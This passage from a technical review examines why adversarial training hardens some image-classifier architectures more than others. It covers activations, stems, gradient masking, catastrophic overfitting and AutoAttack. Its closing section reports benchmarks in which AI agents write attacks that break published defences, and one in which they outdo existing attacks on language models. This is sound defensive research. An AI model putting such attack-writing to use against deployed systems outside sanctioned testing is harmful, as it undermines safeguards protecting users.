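Here σ² is the amount of noise in the labels, and γ is how far the network's average squared error on the training data falls below that noise. Halving the Lipschitz constant takes four times as many parameters. About *n* parameters are enough to fit the data, but fitting it while keeping the Lipschitz constant from growing takes about *n* × *d*.

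The proof assumes that the labels are noisy, that the network's output varies smoothly with its parameters, and that none of the parameters is very large. It also assumes the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or are a mixture of groups that do. Isoperimetry means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs, as happens with high-dimensional Gaussian data. Such a function is therefore very unlikely to match *n* random labels, with a probability of at most about exp(−*nd*/Lip²). A network with *p* parameters can represent roughly e^*p* distinct functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if *p* is at least about *nd*/Lip².

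Bubeck and Sellke compared the bound with the digit experiment, in a discussion they call highly speculative. They estimated the effective dimension of the 60,000 images at 15 to 150, because real digits vary in far fewer ways than their 784 pixels allow. The bound then requires roughly one to ten million parameters, and the networks in the experiment became robust at between 200,000 and three million. The same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters for ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the robust networks of the time.

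I would not rely on these estimates, because the bound concerns L2 and training error, while the experiment measured L∞ and test accuracy. They also depend heavily on the assumption about the inputs. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that for general data, a number of parameters proportional to *n* may be enough. The restriction to squared error matters less, since *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes a later extension that covers common classification losses.

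Capacity in this sense can't explain most of the differences between architectures. The bound depends on the number of parameters, not on how the layers connect, so it can't distinguish between similarly sized networks such as ResNet and ViTAE in the comparison by Liu and colleagues.

### Activation functions

An activation function is the nonlinear operation that a network applies to each value between layers. The traditional choice, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. When an attack's step moves a value across zero, the gradient used to choose that step no longer applies.

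Adversarial training also relies on gradients to update the weights, treating the gradient at the altered image as the gradient of the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, which requires a continuously differentiable function, but they concede that ReLU networks don't meet this condition.

In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) tested the two uses of the gradient separately. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with single-step PGD and a budget of 4/255, then tested it against a 200-step attack. The network always computed its output with ReLU, but in some runs they calculated gradients as if it used a smooth approximation called Parametric Softplus. The approximation has a slope of 0.27 at an input of −0.1, where ReLU's slope is 0, and a slope of 0.73 at +0.1, where ReLU's is 1.

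| Where training used the smooth gradient | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| In the search for alterations | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| In the weight updates | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| In both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

Smooth gradients strengthen the search for adversarial examples. Under a single-step attack, they cut accuracy from 16.9% to 12.9% for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, but only from 48.7% to 48.0% for an adversarially trained one. Most of the benefit to adversarial training came from using smooth gradients in the weight updates.

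Using a smooth function to compute the output as well helped further. Parametric Softplus reached 38.7%, and SiLU, which multiplies each value by a smooth switch between 0 and 1, reached 42.3% with slightly better clean accuracy than ReLU. Repairing gradients alone gave a gain less than half as large as SiLU's 9.3-point advantage. The rest may come from the function's shape.

More computation during training did little to improve robustness. Adding a second attack step raised robust accuracy by 0.6 points, while doubling the length of training lowered it by 1.8 points.

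Smooth activations could account for part of the gap between older and newer designs. ResNet-50 uses ReLU by default, while ConvNeXt and most vision transformers use GELU, which is smooth. Comparing the standard versions therefore also means comparing different activation functions.

### Input layers and normalisation

Some layers contribute more to robustness than others. Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, divided VGG and ResNet networks into six blocks, reset some of the blocks and retrained only those. On CIFAR-10, a network became robust only if its early blocks were adversarially trained. Retraining the first two blocks of a hardened network on clean images removed its robustness but hardly changed its clean accuracy. On ImageNet, the middle blocks mattered as well.

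The reason seems to be that an altered image already produces unusual features after the first block, and later layers can't correct them. This makes the input layer, or stem, a natural place to look for differences between architectures. A vision transformer usually has a patch stem, which cuts the image into 16 × 16 pixel squares and converts each separately with a single linear map. A convolutional stem reaches the same resolution gradually, through several small overlapping filters with an activation after each.

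Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, swapped one stem for the other in three networks of 22 to 29 million parameters. The networks were ViT-S, a transformer; ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network; and Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, which has the overall layout of a transformer but uses convolutions in place of attention. The new stem added at most 0.7 million parameters.

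The researchers trained only against L∞ attacks with a budget of 4/255, and tested with AutoAttack under L∞, L2 and L1. Their basic recipe was 50 epochs from random weights with simple image cropping. The full recipe started from a network pretrained on clean ImageNet images, used heavy augmentation (strong random edits to the training images) and ran for 300 epochs. The table gives robust accuracy first with the patch stem, then with the convolutional stem.

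| Network | Recipe | L∞ (trained) | L2 (untrained) | L1 (untrained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | basic | 37.1% → 37.6% | 28.9% → 40.2% | 8.8% → 18.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T | full | 48.6% → 49.5% | 38.0% → 48.4% | 14.9% → 24.5% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | basic | 31.7% → 33.5% | 20.8% → 40.0% | 4.0% → 23.8% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | full | 44.2% → 45.9% | 36.6% → 49.2% | 14.9% → 27.9% |
| ViT-S | basic | 31.8% → 34.4% | 35.5% → 39.2% | 15.1% → 20.4% |
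| ViT-S | full | 44.0% → 48.1% | 37.5% → 50.4% | 15.1% → 26.7% |

The convolutional stem helped in every case, adding 0.5 to 4.1 points under the trained norm and 4 to 20 points under the untrained norms. If only L∞ results were reported, ConvNeXt-T's stem would seem to hardly matter.

The full-recipe rows are slightly biased towards the convolutional stem. No pretrained networks with that stem existed, so Singh and colleagues took the pretrained weights for all the other layers and then trained the whole network on clean images for another 100 epochs. The basic rows show the same pattern without this bias.

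The benefit does not carry over fully to larger networks. In networks of about 87 million parameters trained for 50 epochs, the convolutional stem raised ViT-B's accuracy from 50.0% to 52.6% under L∞ attacks but lowered it from 33.1% to 31.2% under L1 attacks. ConvNeXt-B's accuracy stayed at about 54.3% under L∞ and rose by only one point under L1. Singh and colleagues leave open why the stem helps so much against norms not used in training.

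Normalisation layers, which keep the values inside a network on a steady scale, could also affect adversarial training. Batch normalisation, the usual kind in ResNets, subtracts each channel's mean over the current batch of images and divides by its standard deviation. At test time, it replaces these batch statistics with running averages from training.

Batch normalisation adjusts each channel using its average over the whole batch, which can cause trouble if clean and altered images have different averages. Suppose a channel averages 0 on clean images and 2 on altered ones. A batch with equal numbers of both has an average of 1, which is wrong for both. The 80/20 mixes in DUMBer could therefore have affected ResNet18, which has batch normalisation, differently from AlexNet, which has none.

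Layer normalisation, the usual kind in transformers and ConvNeXt, computes its averages within a single image, so mixing clean and adversarial images can't produce this mismatch. Networks with batch normalisation can still become robust, though, as Siddiqui and Breuel's did on CIFAR-10 when trained on half-clean batches. Measuring how much harm the mismatch does would require two networks that differ only in their normalisation. Singh and colleagues' comparison of ViT and ConvNeXt can't be used for this, because both use layer normalisation.

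### Attention and convolution

Attacks on convolutional networks and attacks on transformers rely on different frequencies in the image. Any image is a sum of patterns of different frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and gradual shading, and high frequencies carry fine texture and sharp edges.

In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) made adversarial examples for four convolutional networks and three transformers, removed the higher frequencies, and then gradually restored them. With only the lowest frequencies present, undefended convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 classified adversarial examples as accurately as clean images. Their accuracy on the adversarial examples rose to about 40% as more frequencies were restored, then fell to zero once the middle and high frequencies were included. Transformers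 were 10 to 20 points less accurate on adversarial images than on clean ones even with only the low frequencies present.

Adversarial training might help convolutional networks more than transformers because a convolutional network could resist many attacks by ignoring fine texture, while a transformer can't ignore the broad shapes that mostly identify the object. But this is only a guess, because the hardened networks that Chen and colleagues tested were all convolutional. In those networks, low and middle frequencies had begun to matter too, as one would expect if training had closed off the easier route through fine detail.

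The frequency result fits the evidence on transfer attacks better. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026), a review of transformer failures, cites experiments in which adversarial examples transferred poorly between convolutional networks and transformers.

Attention can also interfere with an attack's search. It gives each image patch a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If one score is far above the rest, its weight is almost exactly 1 and the others are almost exactly 0. The gradients through these weights can then become too small for the computer to represent, which leaves the attack with no gradient to follow. Mondal and Jagtap describe this as a side effect of standard adversarial training in transformers, and they describe a remedy that rescales the scores during training.

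*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, April 2026) gives a theoretical analysis of a network with one attention layer followed by a linear layer whose weights never change. Each image belongs to one of two classes. One patch contains a signal that identifies the class, and the other patches contain Gaussian noise at right angles to the signal. The attacker may move every patch by a distance τ, and training always finds the worst such alteration. For the theory to apply, each patch must contain far more values than there are training images, and the initial weights and learning rate must be small.

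Under these assumptions, the outcome depends on how τ compares with the length of the signal, ‖μ‖:

- If τ is smaller than ‖μ‖ by a logarithmic factor, attention learns to pick out the signal patch, much as it does in ordinary training.
- If τ is larger than that but still below ‖μ‖, the perturbations cancel out what attention would have learned. It keeps giving every patch about the same weight, and the transformer behaves like a linear model. It can still become robust, but it needs a clearer signal or more data, and training takes longer by a factor equal to the number of patches.
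- If τ is at least ‖μ‖, every classifier gets at least a quarter of attacked images wrong.

In the first two cases, Zhang and colleagues prove that

$$\text{robust test error} \;\le\; \exp\!\Big(-C\, d\, \mathrm{SNR}^2\,\big(1-\tau/\lVert\mu\rVert\big)^2\Big)$$

where *C* is a constant, *d* is the number of values in a patch and SNR is the ratio of signal to noise. The effect of the budget is steep. If the limit is e⁻²⁰ without an attack, about two in a billion, an attacker with half the signal's length raises it to e⁻⁵, or 0.7%.

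The theory shows how a larger budget could take away a transformer's main advantage without making training fail visibly. Zhang and colleagues ran experiments on synthetic data and noisy versions of standard image sets, and found the predicted dependence on the amount of data and the signal-to-noise ratio. But in a real photograph, the class doesn't depend on a single patch, and nobody knows the length of the signal. The theory also doesn't cover convolutional networks, so it can't be used to predict which family should gain more.

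The stem table contains the best experimental test of attention against convolution. ViT-S and isotropic ConvNeXt-S have the same layout and almost the same size, and differ mainly in which of the two operations their blocks use. With patch stems, their L∞ accuracy was 31.8% and 31.7% after the basic recipe, and 44.0% and 44.2% after the full one, so attention made almost no difference to robustness under the trained norm. It did seem to help against L2 and L1 after the basic recipe, by 15 and 11 points, but this advantage shrank to about a point or less after the full recipe. With convolutional stems and the full recipe, ViT-S led by about two points under L∞.

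### Training recipe and data

The full recipe improved all six networks in the stem table by at least 11 points under L∞, far more than any change of stem did. The order in which the changes are considered also matters. The table below shows results for two of those networks, both with convolutional stems, as Singh and colleagues added the parts of the recipe one at a time.

| Recipe so far | ConvNeXt-T, L∞ | ViT-S, L∞ | ConvNeXt-T's lead |
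|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 37.6% | 34.4% | +3.2 |
| Plus clean pretraining | 42.2% | 44.3% | −2.1 |
| Plus heavy augmentation | 47.5% | 44.0% | +3.5 |
| 300 epochs instead of 50 | 49.5% | 48.1% | +1.4 |

The transformer appears more robust in the second row and less robust in every other row, even though neither architecture changed between rows.

Published robustness results vary even for the same architecture. Singh and colleagues list four versions of the standard ViT-S, from four research groups, with L∞ accuracies of 36.6%, 37.9%, 39.2% and 44.0%. The 36.6% model comes from a study by Bai and colleagues, who tried to train a ResNet-50 and a ViT-S in similar ways. Their ResNet-50 reached 35.5%, about one point lower. Against L1 attacks, however, the ResNet-50 reached only 3.9% and the ViT-S 21.8%. According to Mondal and Jagtap, earlier claims that transformers are more robust often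 came from comparing large, heavily pretrained transformers with smaller convolutional networks.

Sometimes the wrong recipe makes training fail altogether. Singh and colleagues couldn't train a ConvNeXt with heavy augmentation from random weights, but succeeded when they started from a network pretrained on clean images. Other groups had found that heavy augmentation made transformers collapse, and concluded that robust transformers need weak augmentation or a gradual schedule. Transformers pretrained on clean images need neither, so the collapse was due to the starting weights rather than the architecture.

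Training for longer can help or hurt. Singh and colleagues' networks all gained 2 to 6 points when training went from 50 to 300 epochs, while Xie and colleagues' ResNet-50 lost nearly two when it went from 100 to 200. The results on weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also look inconsistent. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022) cites a finding that adversarial training benefits from more weight decay than ordinary training does, but Singh and colleagues saw no effect when they varied it around their default.

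One reason longer training can hurt is hard examples, which are training images that are atypical of their class or mislabeled. An attack increases the error on these images more than on easy ones. For example, suppose a simple classifier converts scores into probabilities with the logistic function, and an attack lowers each score by 1. The probability of a wrong answer rises from 2% to 5% for an easy example with a score of 4, and from 38% to 62% for a hard example with a score of 0.5. Since these errors drive the weight updates, hard examples have even more influence in adversarial training than in ordinary training.

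Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ranked the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network misclassified them during training. Removing the hardest 10,000 raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 53.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.2% to 84.7%. Removing the easiest 10,000 instead lowered robust accuracy to 49.7%.

The researchers also trained networks on only the hardest 10,000 images. Ordinary training reached 77.6% accuracy on clean test images. Adversarial training reached 19.9% on clean images and 8.7% on attacked ones, which is worse than guessing. They argue that under attack a network can only memorise hard examples. In another test, a hardened network correctly classified up to 100% of the hardest 5,000 images under attack if it had trained on them, and 0% if it hadn't.

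The memorising started when the learning rate dropped at epoch 100. Accuracy on the hard training images then began to rise, and robust accuracy on the test set began to fall. This is consistent with the bound on capacity, which applies when a network fits its data more closely than the label noise justifies. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training early could avoid the need for a huge network.

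A shared training schedule can also favour one architecture over another. If one memorises sooner, a fixed stopping point can leave it well past its best while the other is at its peak. Lee and colleagues didn't compare architectures in these experiments, so how much this matters in practice is unclear.

A comparison that is meant to isolate architecture should therefore hold the following fixed:

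- the training images, including any filtering of hard ones, and the data used for pretraining;
- the number of parameters and the amount of computation per image;
- the activation function, stem and normalisation, unless one of them is the subject of the test;
- the norm, the budget and the number of attack steps during training;
- the attack, budget and image resolution used for testing.

The resolution of the test images can change how two networks compare. Singh and colleagues trained at 224 × 224 pixels and found that testing at a somewhat higher resolution added 0.2 points for ViT-S and 2.2 for isotropic ConvNeXt-S. That is ten times the gap between the two at the training resolution.

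The same learning rate, augmentation and stopping point may suit some architectures better than others. These settings should therefore be tuned separately for each architecture, with the same number of attempts, and performance on a separate validation set should determine when training stops.

### Predicting the gain for a new architecture

Given these causes, an image network that nobody has hardened before will probably do better with a smooth activation than with ReLU and, if it is small, with a convolutional stem than with a patch stem. If it is very small, adversarial training may fail completely.

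The size of the gain is much harder to predict, because the effect of each cause depends on the others. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, a convolutional stem raised ViT-S's accuracy under L∞ attacks by 2.6 points without clean pretraining and by 5.2 with it. Heavy augmentation raised ConvNeXt-T's accuracy under L2 attacks by 5.4 points with a convolutional stem but lowered it by 4.3 with a patch stem. Adding up separately measured effects can easily get even the sign of the combined effect wrong.

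Clean accuracy is easy to measure, but it doesn't reliably predict which networks adversarial training will harden. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017) used an automated search that built tens of thousands of architectures for CIFAR-10. They found that accuracy under attack correlated strongly with clean accuracy and only weakly with network size. The strong correlation is partly expected, because a search that large produces many poor networks, and a network that misclassifies most clean images can't do well on altered ones. Among decent networks, clean accuracy can be a very poor guide to robustness. On the credit-scoring task in TabularBench, RLN and VIME had almost the same clean accuracy before adversarial training, but only RLN became robust.

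A more recent measure tracks robustness closely. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and changed it until a network was more than 90% confident that it showed a given class, such as a cat. They repeated this many times and estimated how many independent directions the resulting images vary in. For an undefended network on CIFAR-10, the estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher where this number was lower. But the number can't be used to predict robustness before training, because measuring it requires a trained network, and one could test that network's robustness directly by attacking it.

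The remaining option is a pilot run, but short pilots are unreliable. In the guide to pretrained networks, the model that finished best was not yet among the leaders after a tenth of the training. A pilot has to run long enough for the slower architectures to catch up, which for a large network takes nearly as much computation as the full experiment.

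## Gains that disappear under a stronger attack of the same kind

A network can score well under attack because few adversarial examples exist within the perturbation budget, or because the attack fails to find them. In the second case, the gain disappears under a more thorough search, even with the same network, norm and perturbation budget.

Adversarial training can produce this false gain by itself. Each weight update lowers the loss on the examples the attack found. It can do so either by making the network classify the worst alterations correctly or by producing gradients that mislead the attack's search, and the training loss looks the same in both cases.

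### A loss along one line

Suppose an input is a single number, originally 0, that the attacker may raise to at most 1. The network chooses between two classes, so it makes an error once its loss passes 0.69, where the correct class has a probability of 50%. The table shows three networks whose loss is 0.1 at the original input and reaches 3.1 somewhere in the attacker's range. At a loss of 3.1, the correct class has a probability of only 4.5%, so all three can be fooled.

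| Shape of the loss | At 0 | At 0.25 | At 0.5 | At 1 | One full step finds | Steps of 0.25 find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.1 | 0.85 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Flat up to 0.2, then rising | 0.1 | 0.29 | 1.2 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Curved | 0.1 | 2.35 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.1 |

On the flat loss, the gradient at the starting point is zero, so neither FGSM nor PGD moves, however many steps PGD takes. A random start solves this problem because four starts in five land on the slope. On the curved loss, the gradient points the right way, but a full step jumps over the peak to a point where the loss is 0.1 again, while smaller steps stop at the peak.

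Both are cases of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients mislead the attack's search even though adversarial examples exist nearby. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on published defences, identifies masked or obfuscated gradients as the most common reason for wrong claims of robustness. It reports that later work showed more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective.

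### Label leaking

The first large-scale evidence came from ImageNet, where Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2017), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained convolutional Inception networks on single-step adversarial examples. Some of the adversarially trained networks classified FGSM examples more accurately than clean images. Robustness can't explain this, because an attacker could do better by leaving the images unchanged.

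This happens because FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, so the alteration carries information about the label. If the attack tends to add one faint pattern to cats and another to dogs, a network can learn to identify the class from the pattern. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. It affects single-step attacks most because their alterations are simple and predictable. They avoided it by computing the gradient without the correct label, for example by pushing the image towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. Even so, the hardened networks gained little against multi-step attacks.

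Something similar may explain why the deepfake detectors that Serrano and colleagues trained with FGSM resisted FGSM almost perfectly but often failed against PGD. Because the training examples were fixed in advance, the detectors had no way to weaken the attack's search during training, but they could have learned to recognise the traces left by FGSM's single step.

Tramèr and colleagues returned to ImageNet and found a problem that hiding the label doesn't solve. In networks trained on single-step adversarial examples, the loss was sharply curved close to the images, as in the last row of the table, so the gradient at the image predicted little about the loss a full step away. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient made the single-step attack much more damaging without increasing the total perturbation budget.

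### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training remained attractive because it is fast. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, measured 11 seconds per pass through CIFAR-10 for single-step training and 59 seconds for ten-step PGD, on the same processor and the same 18-layer residual network, PreActResNet-18. But single-step training can collapse abruptly, a failure called catastrophic overfitting, even with a random start before the step, which had seemed to make the method work. In one of Lin's runs, with a budget of 16/255, accuracy under multi-step PGD fell from its peak to almost zero within 18 weight updates, in the ninth of 30 epochs.

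Lin traced the collapse to training images on which the attack's step lowers the loss instead of raising it. In the one-dimensional sketch, this would happen if the curved loss ended at 0.05 instead of 0.1. A few such images existed before the collapse, and the loss was more curved around them than around other images. Their number grew 19-fold in the epoch of the collapse and peaked an epoch later at 66 times its level before the collapse.

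When an altered image has a lower loss than the original, training on it teaches the network nothing about the loss peak between the two. According to Lin, updating the weights on such images makes the loss more curved, so the attack lowers the loss on even more images.

The rising count of these images could be a symptom of the collapse, so the interventions are better evidence. Leaving the images out of training delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. Adding a penalty that limited how abnormally the network's outputs changed on them prevented it at every budget Lin tried. Training on these images therefore speeds up the collapse, but the distortion can develop without that training.

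Lin also looked for where in the network the distortion begins. Before the collapse, the loss was less sensitive to random changes in the weights of the early layers than in those of later layers. Afterwards, it was by far the most sensitive to changes in the early layers, and their largest singular values, which measure how strongly a layer can stretch its input, had nearly tripled. This agrees with Siddiqui and Breuel's finding that the early layers determine whether a network becomes robust on CIFAR-10.

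Lin proposes that the early layers had formed "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which counter a single-step attack without making the network robust. To test this, Lin deleted the largest 10% of the weights in the first five layers of a collapsed network. Accuracy under FGSM fell by 22 percentage points, while accuracy under PGD rose to 2.65%. Deleting small weights had almost no effect, and deleting large ones had less effect in the last few layers than in the early layers.

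The drop under FGSM supports the idea that a few large weights were defeating the training attack. The recovery under PGD is much weaker evidence. Single-step methods that avoid the collapse reach 24% to 28% at this budget, so removing those weights did not make the network robust.

### Budget, noise and architecture

Whether the collapse happens depends heavily on the perturbation budget and on small details of the training method. The table gives Lin's results for PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, measured as accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts and averaged over three runs. The attack on each network used the same perturbation budget as its training.

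| Training method | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step, random start within the budget | 46.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.0 |
| Single step, random start within twice the budget | 47.9% | 36.2% | 27.1% | 8.3% | 11.0 |
| The same, plus Lin's penalty | 48.3% | 36.5% | 28.2% | 13.0% | 11.2 |
| Two-step PGD | 45.3% | 33.0% | 24.3% | 11.2% | 16.4 |
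| Ten-step PGD (20 steps at 32/255) | 50.7% | 38.6% | 29.3% | 16.1% | 59.1 |

At 8/255, training with the ordinary random start gave more robustness than two-step PGD and took two-thirds as long, but at 12/255 it gave none. Without a random start, training gave no robustness even at 8/255, where the network classified 84.3% of clean images correctly but none under AutoAttack.

Stronger noise probably helps because it varies where the step ends. On the curved loss, every full step from 0 ends at the same harmless point. A step from −0.6 ends at 0.4, close to the peak, if the gradient at −0.6 still points upward. The network therefore can't lower its training loss just by keeping one end point safe.

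Robustness after training also depends on chance. On CIFAR-100, the ordinary random start at 8/255 gave an average robust accuracy of 10.6% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 13.1. That average doesn't describe a typical network, because at least one run must have kept much of its robustness while others lost almost all of theirs, even though they shared an architecture, a dataset and a budget.

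Lin also tested WideResNet-34, a deeper and much wider residual network. On CIFAR-10, plain single-step training gave it 86.10% accuracy on clean images but 0.00% under 50-step PGD, while the noise-augmented single-step method kept 49.32% under the same attack. Extra capacity helps a network fit adversarial examples, but it evidently doesn't protect the network from the collapse. Stronger noise was enough to avoid the collapse with the same architecture.

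Xie and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with single-step attacks, using a budget of 4/255, and it didn't collapse. This doesn't prove that ResNet-50 is less prone to collapse than WideResNet-34, because the dataset, budget and recipe all differ.

One could isolate the effect of architecture by training several networks with the same recipe and raising the perturbation budget until each collapsed. Testing at a single budget can badly exaggerate the difference between them. Suppose one network collapses above 7/255 and another above 9/255. Single-step training at 8/255 might leave them with 0% and 46% robust accuracy, although they would have been about equally robust at 6/255. A very large gap between architectures after single-step training may therefore mean only that the budget fell between their collapse thresholds.

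### The parts of AutoAttack

A longer PGD search exposes the collapse, but it can miss other kinds of masking. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, combines four attacks that each address a different weakness of ordinary PGD. It counts an image as correctly classified only if the network withstands all four.

One weakness of PGD is its step size. If the steps are too large, the search keeps overshooting the peak of the loss, and if they are too small, it runs out of steps before getting there. The first part of AutoAttack is a version of PGD that starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls and resumes from the best point found so far. This catches gains that exist only because the earlier attack used the wrong step size.

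The next weakness is the loss. Suppose a network gives the scores 5, 3 and 1 to cat, dog and bird, and the picture shows a cat. Multiplying all its scores by 1,000 changes none of its decisions on any input, so its true robustness stays the same. But the probability of "cat" becomes so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the usual loss to zero, and PGD stops moving. FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so they work with a tiny gradient but have no direction to follow when it is zero.

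The second part of AutoAttack therefore runs the same adaptive search on a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. In its basic form this is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

where *z* stands for the scores, *y* for the correct class, and π₁ and π₃ for the classes with the highest and third-highest scores. The example gives −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves it at −0.5. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at one wrong class at a time. This also helps when the most promising wrong class at the start turns out to be a dead end.

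The third part, FAB, looks for the smallest change that moves an input across the boundary between two classes. It approximates the boundary as flat near the current point, moves towards it and repeats. Because FAB minimises distance instead of raising a loss, it can succeed where raising the loss does not reliably lead to misclassification, but it still needs useful gradients.

The last part of AutoAttack, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that move the network's scores closer to a misclassification. It is usually less efficient than a good gradient-based search, but flat or misleading gradients don't affect it.

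Even soundly trained networks normally lose some accuracy under AutoAttack. In Lin's experiments at 8/255, the network trained with ten-step PGD scored 50.7% under 50-step PGD, and one from a separate set of runs scored 46.4% under AutoAttack. A much larger gap suggests masking. The most extreme case so far is the sequence model Mega, whose accuracy on handwritten digits fell from near-perfect under PGD to about chance under AutoAttack. S4 kept most of its accuracy, so false gains, like real ones, can depend on architecture.

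### The study of repaired networks

In software engineering, researchers often "repair" a network by training it further on inputs that expose its errors. *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) examined 30 papers on testing such networks, found that none used state-of-the-art attacks to evaluate the result, and then measured how much this could matter.

One study trained an undefended CIFAR-10 network for 40 more epochs on clean images and ten-step PGD examples with a budget of 8/255. One version selected some of the training images by neuron coverage, a measure of how many of a network's units a set of inputs activates. The retrained network scored 67.9% under FGSM but 23.8% under AutoAttack, so reporting only the FGSM result would have overstated its robustness by 44 points.

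Adversarial fine-tuning with no special selection of images did better under AutoAttack, at 36.6%. Ghamizi and colleagues also applied it to five networks that were already hardened. The table lists each network by the lead researcher of the group that trained it and shows its robust accuracy before and after.

| Network | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended WideResNet-28 | 30.5% → 68.9% | 0.0% → 85.0% | 0.0% → 36.6% |
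| Engstrom, ResNet-50 | 61.5% → 65.4% | 55.4% → 61.7% | 49.3% → 54.2% |
| Carmon, WideResNet-28 | 70.6% → 77.3% | 63.7% → 73.1% | 59.5% → 57.8% |
| Gowal, WideResNet-28 | 70.4% → 71.7% | 66.3% → 68.8% | 63.4% → 62.2% |
| Gowal, WideResNet-70 | 73.9% → 76.7% | 69.8% → 73.2% | 66.1% → 64.8% |
| Rebuffi, WideResNet-70 | 75.7% → 77.7% | 70.5% → 75.2% | 66.6% → 54.5% |

Fine-tuning seems to have helped all six networks under FGSM and PGD, but under AutoAttack it helped only the undefended network and the ResNet-50. Three of the others dropped by one or two points, which could be chance because Ghamizi and colleagues tested on 1,000 images. The Rebuffi network gained nearly five points under PGD but dropped 12 under AutoAttack, which is too much to be chance.

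The four WideResNets with drops, three small and one large, had already undergone strong adversarial training, often with extra data. Further training with an ordinary recipe may have undone some of the benefit. Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that adversarial training always gave the best improvement among the repairs, but the Carmon and Rebuffi networks were most accurate under AutoAttack when left unrepaired.

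The row for the undefended network has another odd result. After fine-tuning, the network classified 85.0% of images correctly under PGD but only 68.9% under FGSM. PGD has the same budget and more steps, so it should nearly always do at least as much damage, and the 85.0% therefore can't be a measure of robustness. The most likely reason for the gap is that fine-tuning on PGD examples changed the network in a way that misdirects that particular search, though an error in the evaluation could also produce such numbers.

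### When a weaker attacker does better

The same reasoning applies when attackers differ in what they know about the network. A black-box attacker sees only the network's outputs, or transfers examples from a surrogate model. A white-box attacker also has the weights, but could ignore them and do the same. So if a black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, the white-box search has missed some adversarial examples.

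Suppose a network classifies 1,000 clean images correctly. A white-box attack fools it on 100 of them, and a transfer attack fools it on 400. The network's accuracy under the white-box attack is 90%, but its robust accuracy is at most 60%, since the transfer attack uses the same budget. If the two attacks succeed on entirely different images, robust accuracy is at most 50%.

Tramèr and colleagues found that, after single-step training, their ImageNet networks were fooled more often by examples made on other networks than by single-step examples made on the networks' own weights. AutoAttack has a similar check built in, since the gradient-free Square Attack shouldn't succeed on many images where all the gradient-based attacks have failed.

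The absence of this warning sign is less informative, especially for an unusual architecture. Attacks transfer poorly between convolutional networks and transformers, so an attack built on a convolutional surrogate might fail against a transformer even if the transformer's gradients are masked. A surrogate more similar to the target makes the comparison more sensitive.

### AI agents that write attacks

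AutoAttack is still a fixed set of searches, and many defences can't be tested properly without an attack written for them. Writing one used to require an expert, which partly explains why false claims could go uncorrected for years. AI agents can now do some of this work.

AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark by Carlini and colleagues, measures how often AI agents can break image-classifier defences. It contains 51 working implementations from 46 papers and 24 simplified defences from a self-study course. An agent breaks a defence if it reduces the classifier's accuracy to less than half its clean accuracy within a standard budget. In the first version, from March 2025, each attempt cost less than four dollars. The most successful agent on the real defences broke about a fifth of them, and another agent broke three-quarters of the simplified ones.

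By July of that year, the final version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reported that a combination of agents broke more than a third of the real defences and almost nine in ten of the simplified ones. AI models have improved a great deal since then, so both figures are best read as minimums.

Much of the gap between real and simplified defences came from the state of the research code. In the March version, no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of one software library, so a defence may have resisted these agents because its code was old. The researchers also sometimes had to simplify a defence or guess its settings, and they warn against treating a break in the benchmark as conclusive evidence about the original method.

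Agents have also begun to improve on published attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), they devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing ones.

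## What happens when the attack is rebuilt against the hardened network

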